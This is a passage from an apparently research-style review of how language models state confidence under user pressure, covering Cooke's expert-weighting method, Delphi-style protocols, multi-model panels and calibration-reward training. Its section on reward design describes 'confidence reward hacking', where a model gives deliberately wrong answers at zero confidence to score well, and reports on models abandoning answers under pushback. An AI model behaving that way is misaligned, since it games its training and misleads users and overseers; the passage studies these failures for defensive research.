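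This is reassuring, since the labels had no bearing on the logic. However, it is a weak test of pressure, because nobody argued for a particular rating and average confidence was already between about 4.0 and 4.7, which left little room to rise. Confidence can also stay stable while judgement gets worse. In the same task, 505 people rated illogical comments at about 3.4 when the label named a human as the main author and 2.4 without a label, yet their confidence hardly changed.

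Asking a model how confident it is can weaken its resistance to pressure. This happened in 12 of the 18 pairs of model and question set in the persuasion experiment. Huang, Kwak and An had expected the opposite, because expressing an attitude can strengthen people's resistance. They suggest that giving a rating may expose hidden uncertainty, that the rating may have little connection to anything stable inside the model, or that the extra task may make it harder for the model to keep its answer.

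The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Asking for an unrelated rating as a control, such as the difficulty of the question's vocabulary, would show whether any extra task has the same effect. The count of 12 is also weak evidence of a general rule, because 18 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 24% of the time. The effect seems to depend on the model. Qwen 2.5 72B became less resistant in every condition. Llama 3.2 3B mostly improved, but it had resisted only 3.5% of the time and so could hardly get worse. All six models are older or smaller than current frontier systems.

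That experiment recorded stated confidence while a persuader argued for a wrong answer. But its main analysis groups the ratings by when the answer changed, so it doesn't show whether a supervisor's message affects confidence differently from a polite one. So for most kinds of pressure, there is evidence only about answers or token probabilities.

| Kind of pressure | Largest average effect on answers | Effect on stated confidence |
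| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimed expertise or authority | varies greatly between models and designs | no separate results |
| Approval or criticism | no comparable results | rises after both |
| Polite wording | resistance rises by 8 points | no separate results |
| Anger, joy or encouragement | accuracy changes by 2 points | no results |
| High stakes | accuracy changes by 4 points | no results |
| Threats | no clear test | no clear test |
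| Authorship labels | little change in ratings | almost none |

Researchers could fill most of these gaps by adding one question to an existing design. Yang and colleagues already keep the push identical across conversations and vary only the opening. Researchers could ask for the model's confidence at the end of a copy of each conversation, then compare the numbers across openings to measure the effect of a title, an insult or a threat. Using a copy would keep the question from affecting the model's answers in the original conversation.

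## Cooke's method and other ways of eliciting confidence from experts

Governments and companies often need a number that nobody can measure, such as the chance that a volcano will erupt this year or how far melting ice sheets will raise sea level. They ask experts, who share some weaknesses with language models. Many experts are overconfident. They influence one another when they meet, and they often answer to a client who prefers a particular result. Analysts therefore use elicitation protocols, which are fixed procedures for getting probabilities from experts and combining them.

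Poor calibration is the best documented of these problems. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) collected 49 studies in which 516 experts gave ranges for quantities in their own fields. The analysts knew the true values or learned them later. Only 133 of the experts (26%) passed a statistical test that about 95% of calibrated experts should pass. Most of them therefore misjudged how much they knew, but the exact share means little, because the test is more likely to detect poor calibration when there are more questions, and the studies used between 8 and 48.

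### Cooke's calibration score

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known remedy, the Classical Model, in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It tests each expert's probabilities against data, much as a scientist would test a hypothesis. Analysts have since applied it to nuclear safety, food-borne disease and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

Experts first answer seed questions. The analyst knows the answers or will learn them later, but the experts don't know them. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. For each question, experts state three numbers, their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An expert who answers 100, 250 and 600 thinks there is a 5% chance that the true number is 100 or less, an even chance that it is 250 or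 less, and a 5% chance that it is above 600.

These three numbers create four intervals. If an expert is calibrated, the true values fall in them with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, so 20 seed questions should produce counts of about 1, 9, 9 and 1. The relative entropy I measures how far the observed shares sₖ are from these probabilities pₖ:

I = Σₖ sₖ · ln(sₖ / pₖ)

I is zero when the shares match exactly, and an empty interval adds nothing to the sum. With N seed questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2NI. The score is roughly the chance that a calibrated expert would do at least as badly through bad luck.

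Suppose expert A's counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1. The last two shares match their targets, so I = 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.45) = 0.022. Multiplying by 2N = 40 gives 0.89. A chi-square variable exceeds that 83% of the time, so A's score is 0.83. Expert B's counts are 6, 4, 4 and 6, so I is 0.751, 2NI is 30.0 and the score is about 1.4 in a million. The table adds two more invented experts.

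| Expert | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | Calibration score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, well calibrated | 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.83 |
| B, ranges too narrow | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.0000014 |
| C, estimates too low | 0 | 0 | 18 | 2 | 0.000004 |
| D, ranges never miss | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.24 |

Expert B's 90% ranges contained the true value only 8 times in 20. Expert C's ranges contained it 18 times, as expected, but every median was too low, which a count of hits would miss. Expert D loses little for getting all 20 hits, because a calibrated expert has a 12% chance of doing the same.

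### From the score to a weight

An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless, so Cooke's method also scores information. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, then extends it by 10% on each side. The information score compares the expert's distribution with an even spread over that interval:

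information = Σₖ pₖ · ln(pₖ / rₖ)

Here rₖ is the share of the whole interval that the expert's kth interval covers. If the whole interval runs from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. Quantiles of 40, 50 and 60, which span half the range, score 1.15, roughly twice as much.

An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the average information score, but is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. If expert A's average information is 0.55 and expert B's is 1.15, the products are 0.46 and 0.0000016, so B has practically no influence despite giving ranges half as wide. Calibration usually affects the weights more than information does, because the best and worst calibration scores within a study generally differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, while information scores vary much less. The analyst scores the combined forecast on the seed questions as if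 it were another expert, and chooses the cut-off that gives it the best score.

The combined forecast is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their quantiles would be easier but can produce false precision. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the quantiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider unlikely. Averaging the distributions spreads the probability over both ranges. On the ground beef question, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the combined distributions were close to the true value of 200.

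### Performance weights on new questions

Weights that analysts choose to fit the seed questions will do well on those questions. The target questions would be a better test, but analysts seldom learn their answers. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, therefore split each study's seed questions repeatedly, using 80% to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights got a higher combined score than equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. If the two were equally good, performance weights would win that many studies less than once in five million tries.

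Performance weights did better than equal weights mainly by giving narrower ranges, with little loss of calibration. On the test questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. So a client who wants only calibrated ranges could weight every expert equally and skip the seed questions. Performance weights helped most when a panel included one outstanding expert. The combined score with performance weights was on average twice that with equal weights in studies where a single expert received all the weight, and 1.4 times in the others.

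Earlier tests gave conflicting results on whether there was any advantage. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) questioned how the method performs on new data. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) split the seed questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of these 26 comparisons, which would happen by chance about once in 200 tries if the comparisons were independent.

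Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, use a coin example to show that Clemen's procedure is biased against performance weights. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert looks four times as credible as the second, and the combined forecast for the missing tail falls to 32%. Leaving out one head likewise lowers the forecast for that head to 32%, so every forecast is worse than the one the full data would give.

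The 2019 paper by Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts are just luck. The researchers shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts with random mixes of answers. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration score should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled panels' averages in only two or three studies. It did so in 20. Good calibration therefore carries over from one question to another, at least within the same study. The test can't show whether it also carries over when someone presses the expert for a different answer.

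### Objections and dependent seed questions

Clemen also asked whether the weights reward honest answers on every question, and they don't always. An expert who knows all 20 answers and gives very narrow ranges around them gets a calibration score of 0.24, like expert D. If she deliberately placed one range too high and another too low, her counts would be 1, 9, 9 and 1, her score would be a perfect 1, and her weight would quadruple. Colson and Cooke reply that the combined score rewards honesty in the long run, when an expert reports how often values will fall in each interval over many questions. This flaw may matter little for human experts, who rarely know the answers to seed questions, but it matters more for a language model, which may have read the answers during training. Its results would then reflect its memory and give little indication of how it handles uncertainty.

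A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score would avoid this flaw, but Cooke objects to adding up scores for single questions. In his example, two forecasters each state the chance of rain for 1,000 days, using ten probabilities from 5% to 95% equally often. For the first, it rains exactly as often as stated. For the second, it never rains on days with a forecast below 50% and always rains on the rest. Converted to Brier scores, where lower is better, the first forecaster gets 0.17 and the second, who is badly calibrated, gets 0.08. Cooke takes this as a warning about the Brier score, but many users would reasonably prefer the second forecaster, because once they noticed the pattern they would know exactly which days it would rain. The disagreement is about whether calibration matters more than discrimination.

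Critics also doubt that seed questions measure the expertise a target question needs. Someone who remembers past food prices well may not understand how a new trade barrier would affect prices. Analysts respond by choosing seed questions close to the target, but this creates another problem because closely related quantities tend to move together.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examines what happens when the answers to seed questions are correlated. Suppose the questions ask about the price of bread in 20 regions, and an unexpected drought raises all 20 prices. Many of the prices will then land above the ranges of an expert who gave sensible ones, all because of one surprise, but the chi-square calculation treats these misses as independent. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected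 up to 68% of them.

His simplest correction replaces the number of seed questions with an effective number, N divided by a "design effect" that grows with the correlation between questions. In three studies of political violence, conflict and oil markets, he estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If expert B's 20 questions were worth only 12 independent ones, B's score would rise from 1.4 in a million to about 4 in 10,000, and expert A's from 0.83 to 0.91. B would still get almost no weight, but the correction matters more for experts whose scores are closer together. When Calleo assumed design effects between 1.25 and 2 in 45 published studies, more than 5% of the weight moved between experts in 29% to 44% of the studies.

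Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, even thousands of questions are worth no more than about 15 independent ones. The size of the correction is also uncertain, because conclusions about individual experts depend on how the analyst models the correlation.

### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Cooke's method corrects for poor calibration after the experts have answered, while other protocols focus on how experts influence one another before they settle on an answer. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that an analyst can combine judgements with a mathematical rule or have the experts reach a consensus through discussion.

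**Delphi**, which dates from the 1950s, keeps the experts apart. Each receives the same briefing and privately submits an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. Nobody has to contradict a senior colleague or back down in public, but everyone can still see what the majority thinks. A study with three rounds typically takes three to four months.

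SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, allows open discussion but has experts make individual judgements first. *Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita et al., 2024) describes one technique, in which each expert places chips in bins to show their probabilities. The group then discusses the differences with a facilitator and agrees on one distribution. *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan, 2023) says the experts try to agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing their discussion, so they can accept the result without giving up their own opinions. A good facilitator is essential, because a forceful speaker can still dominate the discussion.

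Hemming's *The IDEA protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes a procedure whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first studies the problem alone and gives a private, anonymous estimate. The experts then see the group's estimates, discuss them with a facilitator, and each give a second private estimate. The analyst combines these second estimates. An expert can therefore appear to agree during the discussion and still submit a different number.

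Analysts who use Cooke's method often borrow such precautions. Barons and Aspinall (2019), in *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, had ten specialists give every estimate confidentially to an independent facilitator, to encourage honest answers and limit the influence of peers. Their seed questions were about past changes in food prices, which share causes such as the price of oil, so Calleo's correction could matter in a study like this.

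Confidentiality offers less protection from clients. Experts know that someone will check their answers to the seed questions, while nobody may ever check a forecast of sea level in 2300. An expert who wants to please a ministry could answer the seed questions honestly, earn a high weight and then skew the forecast. Scoring the seed questions can reveal such a bias only if it also affects those answers.

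### Weighting a panel of language models

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) applied these methods to language models by treating several models as a panel of experts. One panel consisted of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.4, and another added Qwen 3.5 Plus, Qwen 3.5 35B, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model stated a probability for every option in multiple-choice questions from MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. In each subject, 20% of the questions served as seeds and the rest tested the weighted panel.

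Zheng and Zhang call their method "Cooke weighting", but it leaves out Cooke's calibration score, information score and cut-off. They score each model by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, which is a proper scoring rule, and weight the model in proportion to the exponential of that score. These weights are much more even than Cooke's. If the three models' averages on the seed questions matched their averages across MMLU-Pro, Claude would get 41% of the weight, Gemini 35% and GPT-5.4 24%.

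The table shows the results for the seven-model panel on MMLU-Pro. As in the forecasting tournament, the Brier score runs from 0 to 2. A confident error is a wrong answer given with more than 70% confidence.

| Method | Accuracy | Brier score | Confident errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 88.0% | 0.231 | 3.3% |
| Majority vote | 84.2% | 0.259 | 5.0% |
| Equal weights | 83.8% | 0.277 | 1.8% |
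| One weight per model | 87.0% | 0.246 | 1.8% |
| Separate weights for each subject | 87.8% | 0.231 | 1.8% |

Weighting the models by performance clearly worked better than weighting them equally. But the weighted panel was no more accurate than its best member and had the same Brier score, so its main benefit was fewer confident errors. On the easier MMLU, the panel beat Claude, 94.3% to 93.5%.

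A panel can make fewer confident errors and still be worse calibrated. On MMLU-Pro, the three-model panel's expected calibration error was 0.114 with Cooke weighting and 0.051 with a majority vote. The weighted panel was right 88% of the time and rarely made confident errors, so it was probably underconfident. When models disagree, averaging their probabilities lowers the combined confidence, even if the panel's preferred answer is right.

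Another experiment showed why the choice of seed questions matters. Zheng and Zhang mixed three real models with five artificial experts that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics, a flaw that seed questions in other subjects did not reveal. With equal weights, the panel answered 67% of economics questions correctly. One overall weight per model raised this to 85%, and separate weights for each subject raised it to 89%.

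### Simulated Delphi panels

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the human experts with language models. Each panel has five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all running on one model. Each persona gives an estimate with reasons, another copy of the model summarizes the answers anonymously, and the personas then revise their answers.

To test the estimates against known answers, the researchers had panels predict how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. They hid one published success rate at a time and provided the others. The predictions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the remaining agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Their calibration error was 1.6 to 4.1 points, but this compares predicted success rates with actual ones and doesn't measure confidence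 in an answer. The personas' uncertainty ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases. The test used a single round without feedback, so it supports averaging several estimates but provides no evidence that the Delphi discussion helps.

Lorenz and Fritz also compared the models with human panels on questions without known answers. GPT-5.1's estimates of the chance that an attacker with AI assistance could develop malware differed from one human panel's by 5.0 points on average, less than the 16.6 points between two human panels. The models agreed less with experts on distant or open-ended questions. Both models' median estimate of sea-level rise from ice sheets by 2050 under high warming was about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120.

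The personas were less diverse than their job titles suggest. In a ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models remained at 4.4. The personas also shared mistakes. The briefing for one question listed a 30% chance that victims pay a ransom and an average payment of $550,000. Experts were supposed to estimate the payment when a victim pays, but four of the five personas in each panel started from the average over all attacks. When the researchers clarified the question, the models' estimates moved closer to the human ones.

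### Ranges that are too narrow

Models' stated uncertainty ranges are often far too narrow. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models gave an estimate and a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time. If we adapt Cooke's formula to two outcomes, inside and outside the range, a typical result for even the best model on 20 seed questions would have a calibration score below one in a billion.

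Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, and its typical error was about 23% of the true value. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 9.5% and about 91%. More reasoning effort didn't consistently help. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium effort and then hardly changed. Across all the reasoning models, neither accuracy nor the share of ranges containing the true value improved significantly. Some comparisons between effort levels are unreliable because models answered different numbers of questions. At low effort, for example, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions.

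Hobor and colleagues corrected the ranges with a method called conformal prediction. They used 30% of the questions to measure how large a model's errors were relative to the width of its ranges, then used that ratio to widen its ranges on the remaining questions. For example, a model might estimate 20% with a range of 18% to 22%. If its errors were usually no more than three times the width of its ranges, the corrected range would be 8% to 32%. After this correction, close to 95% of the ranges in most groups contained the true value. The method guarantees this coverage only if new questions resemble those used for the correction, and questions from a user who is arguing with the model may not.

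### Can a protocol protect a model from pressure?

Developers could borrow the private first estimate from Delphi and IDEA. Suppose a physician describes a case and objects to the model's diagnosis, and the model then agrees with the physician. If the system had also sent the description to a separate copy of the model, it could show the physician both answers and the confidence stated for each. The objection can't have affected the copy's answer, because the copy never received it.

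This works less well if the physician also mentions a new blood test, because the private estimate is then out of date. The system would need to pass on the test result without the physician's opinion, but real messages often mix the two. Developers should also keep the private estimate out of the chat model's context, because including a model's earlier answer can inflate its confidence.

A separate questioner offers models less protection from pressure than it offers people. Human experts may speak more freely to a facilitator in private because their colleagues and clients won't hear the answer. But a private grader made little difference to the models that Shapira and colleagues tested. A model's stated confidence seems to depend on whether the claim is in the text it reads. Asking for confidence in a fresh conversation removes that influence, but probably not if the questioner passes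 on the whole argument.

For the same reason, Delphi's anonymous feedback could put pressure on a model, as the invented peers in *Geometric Parrots* did. The gap between personas in Scalable Delphi might have shrunk because of conformity rather than good arguments.

Adding more copies of a model doesn't solve this. If five independent experts are each right 80% of the time on a two-option question, a majority of them will be right 94% of the time. Five copies that always make the same mistakes will still be right only 80% of the time, even though they always agree. Real copies fall between these cases, and an argument that sways one will often sway the others. Different models are a better choice, though they may share errors from similar training data.

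A more basic limitation is that seed questions asked calmly can't show how a chatbot will handle real users, who may be angry, insistent or mistaken. In a study such as Barons and Aspinall's, experts answer the seed and target questions under the same confidential conditions, so their calibration has a fair chance of carrying over. The protocol keeps some of the pressure away while they answer, but doesn't make them immune to it.

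Çelebi and colleagues calibrated models' token probabilities on neutral questions, but GPT-4 was still far too confident in the wrong answers it took from a false expert. Their experiment measured token probabilities, but there is no obvious reason to expect stated confidence to behave differently.

### Seed questions asked under pressure

The natural remedy is to ask seed questions under the same pressure as the real ones. A developer would collect questions with known answers, similar to the real ones in subject and difficulty and preferably recent enough that the model can't have memorized the answers. The model would answer each question in three separate conversations: one calm, one with a neutral follow-up, and one with the kind of pushback that real users send. The neutral follow-up is needed because some models' stated confidence changes whenever a conversation continues.

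The simulated users have to be right about as often as real ones, so that a model can't do well just by ignoring them. The pushback also needs to vary, because a model that withstands an opposing opinion may still give in to a bare objection. If fifty questions are all followed by the same angry sentence, they mostly test how a model responds to that sentence, which is a version of Calleo's problem with dependent seed questions.

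The developer would then score each condition separately. Suppose a model's counts in calm conversations match expert A's, giving a calibration score of 0.83. Under pressure, users suggest figures that are too high as often as too low, and the model shifts its ranges towards those figures without changing the ranges' width. More true values then fall above and below the ranges. If the counts become 6, 4, 4 and 6, the calibration score drops to 1.4 in a million, although the information score is unchanged. For questions with a single right answer, the developer could compare the ECE and Brier score between conditions instead.

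These results could be incorporated into Zheng and Zhang's weights with little modification. They already calculate a separate weight for each subject, and their formula allows questions to be grouped by any observable feature. A developer could also group questions by type of pressure. A model that is reliable on medical questions asked without pressure but gives in to a claimed authority would then lose weight only when a user claims authority. Twenty seed questions for each of five kinds of pressure in ten subjects would require 1,000 questions. Few human experts would agree to answer that many, but a model can do so quickly.

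Zheng and Zhang, Lorenz and Fritz, and Hobor and colleagues all asked their questions without social pressure. The experiments closest to a test of Cooke's method under such pressure compare a model's confidence with known answers before and after pushback, as Tran's *Not One Belief* does. They contain most of what the test needs, but they describe how models behave rather than using the results to decide how much weight a model's next answer should get.

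## Training for calibrated confidence, and whether it survives pressure

Developers can score a model's confidence on questions with known answers and use the score to train the model. In 2025 and 2026, several groups did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each question many times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. The trained models became much better calibrated, but the groups tested them on single questions, with no user disputing the answers.

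### A reward for honest confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Under this reward a guess costs nothing, and it makes no difference how sure the model sounds. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed subtracting a penalty for miscalibration. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons about a question, answers it, writes an analysis of what could be wrong and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

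R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score of a single answer. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

E[R] = p · [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) · q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p, which makes the last term zero. The expected reward is then p², so it is still higher for answers that are more likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49 if the model states 70% confidence, while one with a 30% chance has at most 0.09.

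### Rewards that invite deliberate mistakes

The reward for correctness is essential because a model can give deliberately wrong answers and still be perfectly calibrated. If the reward were only −(q − y)², a model with a 40% chance of being right would score −0.24 on average by trying to answer and stating 40% confidence. It could get 0, the best possible score, by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

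The table shows the expected reward for an honest attempt with a 40% chance of success. A deliberate error stated with 0% confidence gets a reward of 0 in every row, so the error gets the higher reward wherever the table shows a negative value.

| Reward | Honest attempt |
| --- | --- |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | +0.16 |
| Squared error alone | −0.24 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | −0.08 |
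| Correctness plus a logarithmic score | −0.27 |
| Brier-log hybrid | +0.09 |

The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes uncertainty so heavily that a model gets a higher expected reward by deliberately answering wrong whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues had already proved that any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

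Tan and colleagues generalize this result. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. The model never gains by misreporting its confidence or choosing a worse answer if and only if two conditions hold. First, f′(q)/(q − 1) and g′(q)/q are equal and never positive. Second, when confidence is close to zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR meets both conditions, since both ratios equal −2 and both rewards are 0 at zero confidence. In experiments, they found that models trained with rewards that fail either condition can learn to exploit them on some questions, while rewards that meet both resisted exploitation.

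Rewards that pass this test can still penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, RLCR lowers its expected reward by 0.04 whether it states 90% or 50% instead of 70%. The Brier-log hybrid gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence, so the same model loses 0.13 by stating 90% and 0.05 by stating 50%. A developer who worries mainly about confident errors might prefer the hybrid. Tan and colleagues found that such rewards tend to shift a model's calibration in the expected direction.

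### What RLCR achieved on single questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table compares the trained model with the untrained model and with one trained by ordinary RLVR. It gives expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points. "Other tasks" means six question sets on trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

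| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other tasks accuracy | Other tasks ECE | Other tasks AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 7 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |

RLVR made the model more accurate but left its stated confidence useless. Its ECE of 37 points, AUROC of 0.50 and Brier score of 0.37 are what a model with 63% accuracy would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer. RLCR was almost as accurate, and its stated confidence gave some indication of whether an answer was correct. Its Brier score was 0.21, somewhat better than the 0.24 it would have got by stating its average accuracy, 62%, every time.

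Most of the gain in calibration came from the reward. When the researchers asked the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number, its ECE fell only from 37 to 34 points. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose to 9 points.

On HotpotQA, the likelihood that the RLVR model assigned to its answer separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72. But these likelihoods were far too high, with an ECE of 36 points. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually commits to an answer while reasoning, so by the time it writes the answer down, it gives those words a probability close to 1.

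RLCR's confidence was also more consistent across attempts than RLVR's. If a model gives several incompatible answers to the same question, the confidence it states for them should add up to no more than 100%. RLCR's totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA and often exceeded it on other tasks, but RLVR's were higher still. A model whose totals exceed 100% might state equally high confidence in its own answer and in a user's conflicting one.

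On mathematics, RLCR and a separate confidence model both reduced expected calibration error from 26 to 10 points, but the separate model was better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones (0.78 against 0.67). RLCR caught up on this measure when the researchers first trained the language model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1. That extra training lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

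### Too few numbers to learn from

Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model produces. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems. Their stated confidence clustered at the same high values whether the answer was right or wrong. Wang and colleagues also proved that training's effect on any confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it.

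Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence in 98 out of 100 attempts and 60% in the other two. Stating the honest figure, 60%, earns a higher reward on average, but training pushes the model towards it only about one-thirteenth as strongly as if the model stated the two figures equally often. With 32 attempts per question, as in RLCR's training, about half of the time no attempt would state 60%.

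When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not improve, and the model kept using only a few confidence values. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 10% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches a model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. The base model attempted each question 50 times. Each response then got a target confidence halfway between the share of attempts that succeeded and its own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 attempts succeeded, the target was 80% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones, which averages to the 60% success rate. Because 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, the researchers then picked equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learned its confidence from all of these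 responses but its reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it would not imitate mistakes.

Starting RLCR training from CalibSFT reduced ECE from 14.5 to 8.6 points on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 points on general reasoning. It also raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on general reasoning. RLCR without CalibSFT had already improved on the untrained model's AUROC, from 0.72 to 0.82 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.69 on general reasoning, which weakens the claim that RLCR fails to improve discrimination.

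In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to writing confidence as text. If a model with a 70% chance of being right states 60% half of the time and 80% the other half, its average is correct, but its expected penalty is 0.01 higher than if it always stated 70%. Training therefore favours one fixed number in each situation. That number could still differ between situations, but the models settled on a few values that they used for both right and wrong answers.

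Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, reserves two special tokens for high and low confidence, and computes confidence from the model's relative probability for the two. This value varies smoothly, so training can adjust it directly instead of relying on the model to sample a better number. They report better accuracy and calibration than with earlier methods on mathematics and code. However, the model no longer states this confidence itself. A developer could display the value to users, but a model asked in conversation how sure it is would still generate a number as ordinary text.

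### Does calibration cost accuracy?

In the original experiments, RLCR caused almost no loss of accuracy. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the method on three models and found a larger loss in one. Its mathematics results are averages over six benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLVR | AUROC, RLCR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
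| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40 | 22 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 32 | 16 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Llama 8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 59.5% | 52.1% | 35 | 29 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

The reward may explain some of the loss. Under RLVR, a right answer always scores 1 more than a wrong one. Under RLCR, it scores 2q more, where q is the model's stated confidence, so at 10% confidence the difference is only 0.2. This gives the model less incentive to improve on problems it rarely solves.

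Lee and Lee ask the model for a second rating, of confidence in its reasoning. Their reward penalizes any gap between the two ratings when the answer is right and any confidence in the reasoning when it is wrong. This recovered much of the lost accuracy (56.7% for the Llama model) and reduced ECE in all three models. But the extra penalties also favor stating slightly too little confidence. If both had a weight of 0.5, a model with a 70% chance of being right would maximize its expected reward by stating about 63%. Since most models are overconfident, lowering their stated confidence can reduce ECE without making them better at judging their answers.

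### Why the guarantee may not reach an argument

A model's calibration depends on the set of inputs it is measured on, so a model that is calibrated on one set can be badly calibrated on another, even if its behaviour hasn't changed.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in separate conversations, states 90% confidence each time, and gets 90 right. Users then object to 10% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, which makes 9 right and 5 wrong. If the model keeps all its answers and still states 90%, it is calibrated across the 100 conversations. But only 64% of the 14 answers that users objected to are right, so the model is 26 points overconfident on those. This gap arises because users object more often to wrong answers. Real pressure may also make the model abandon right answers, which widens the gap unless its stated confidence falls too.

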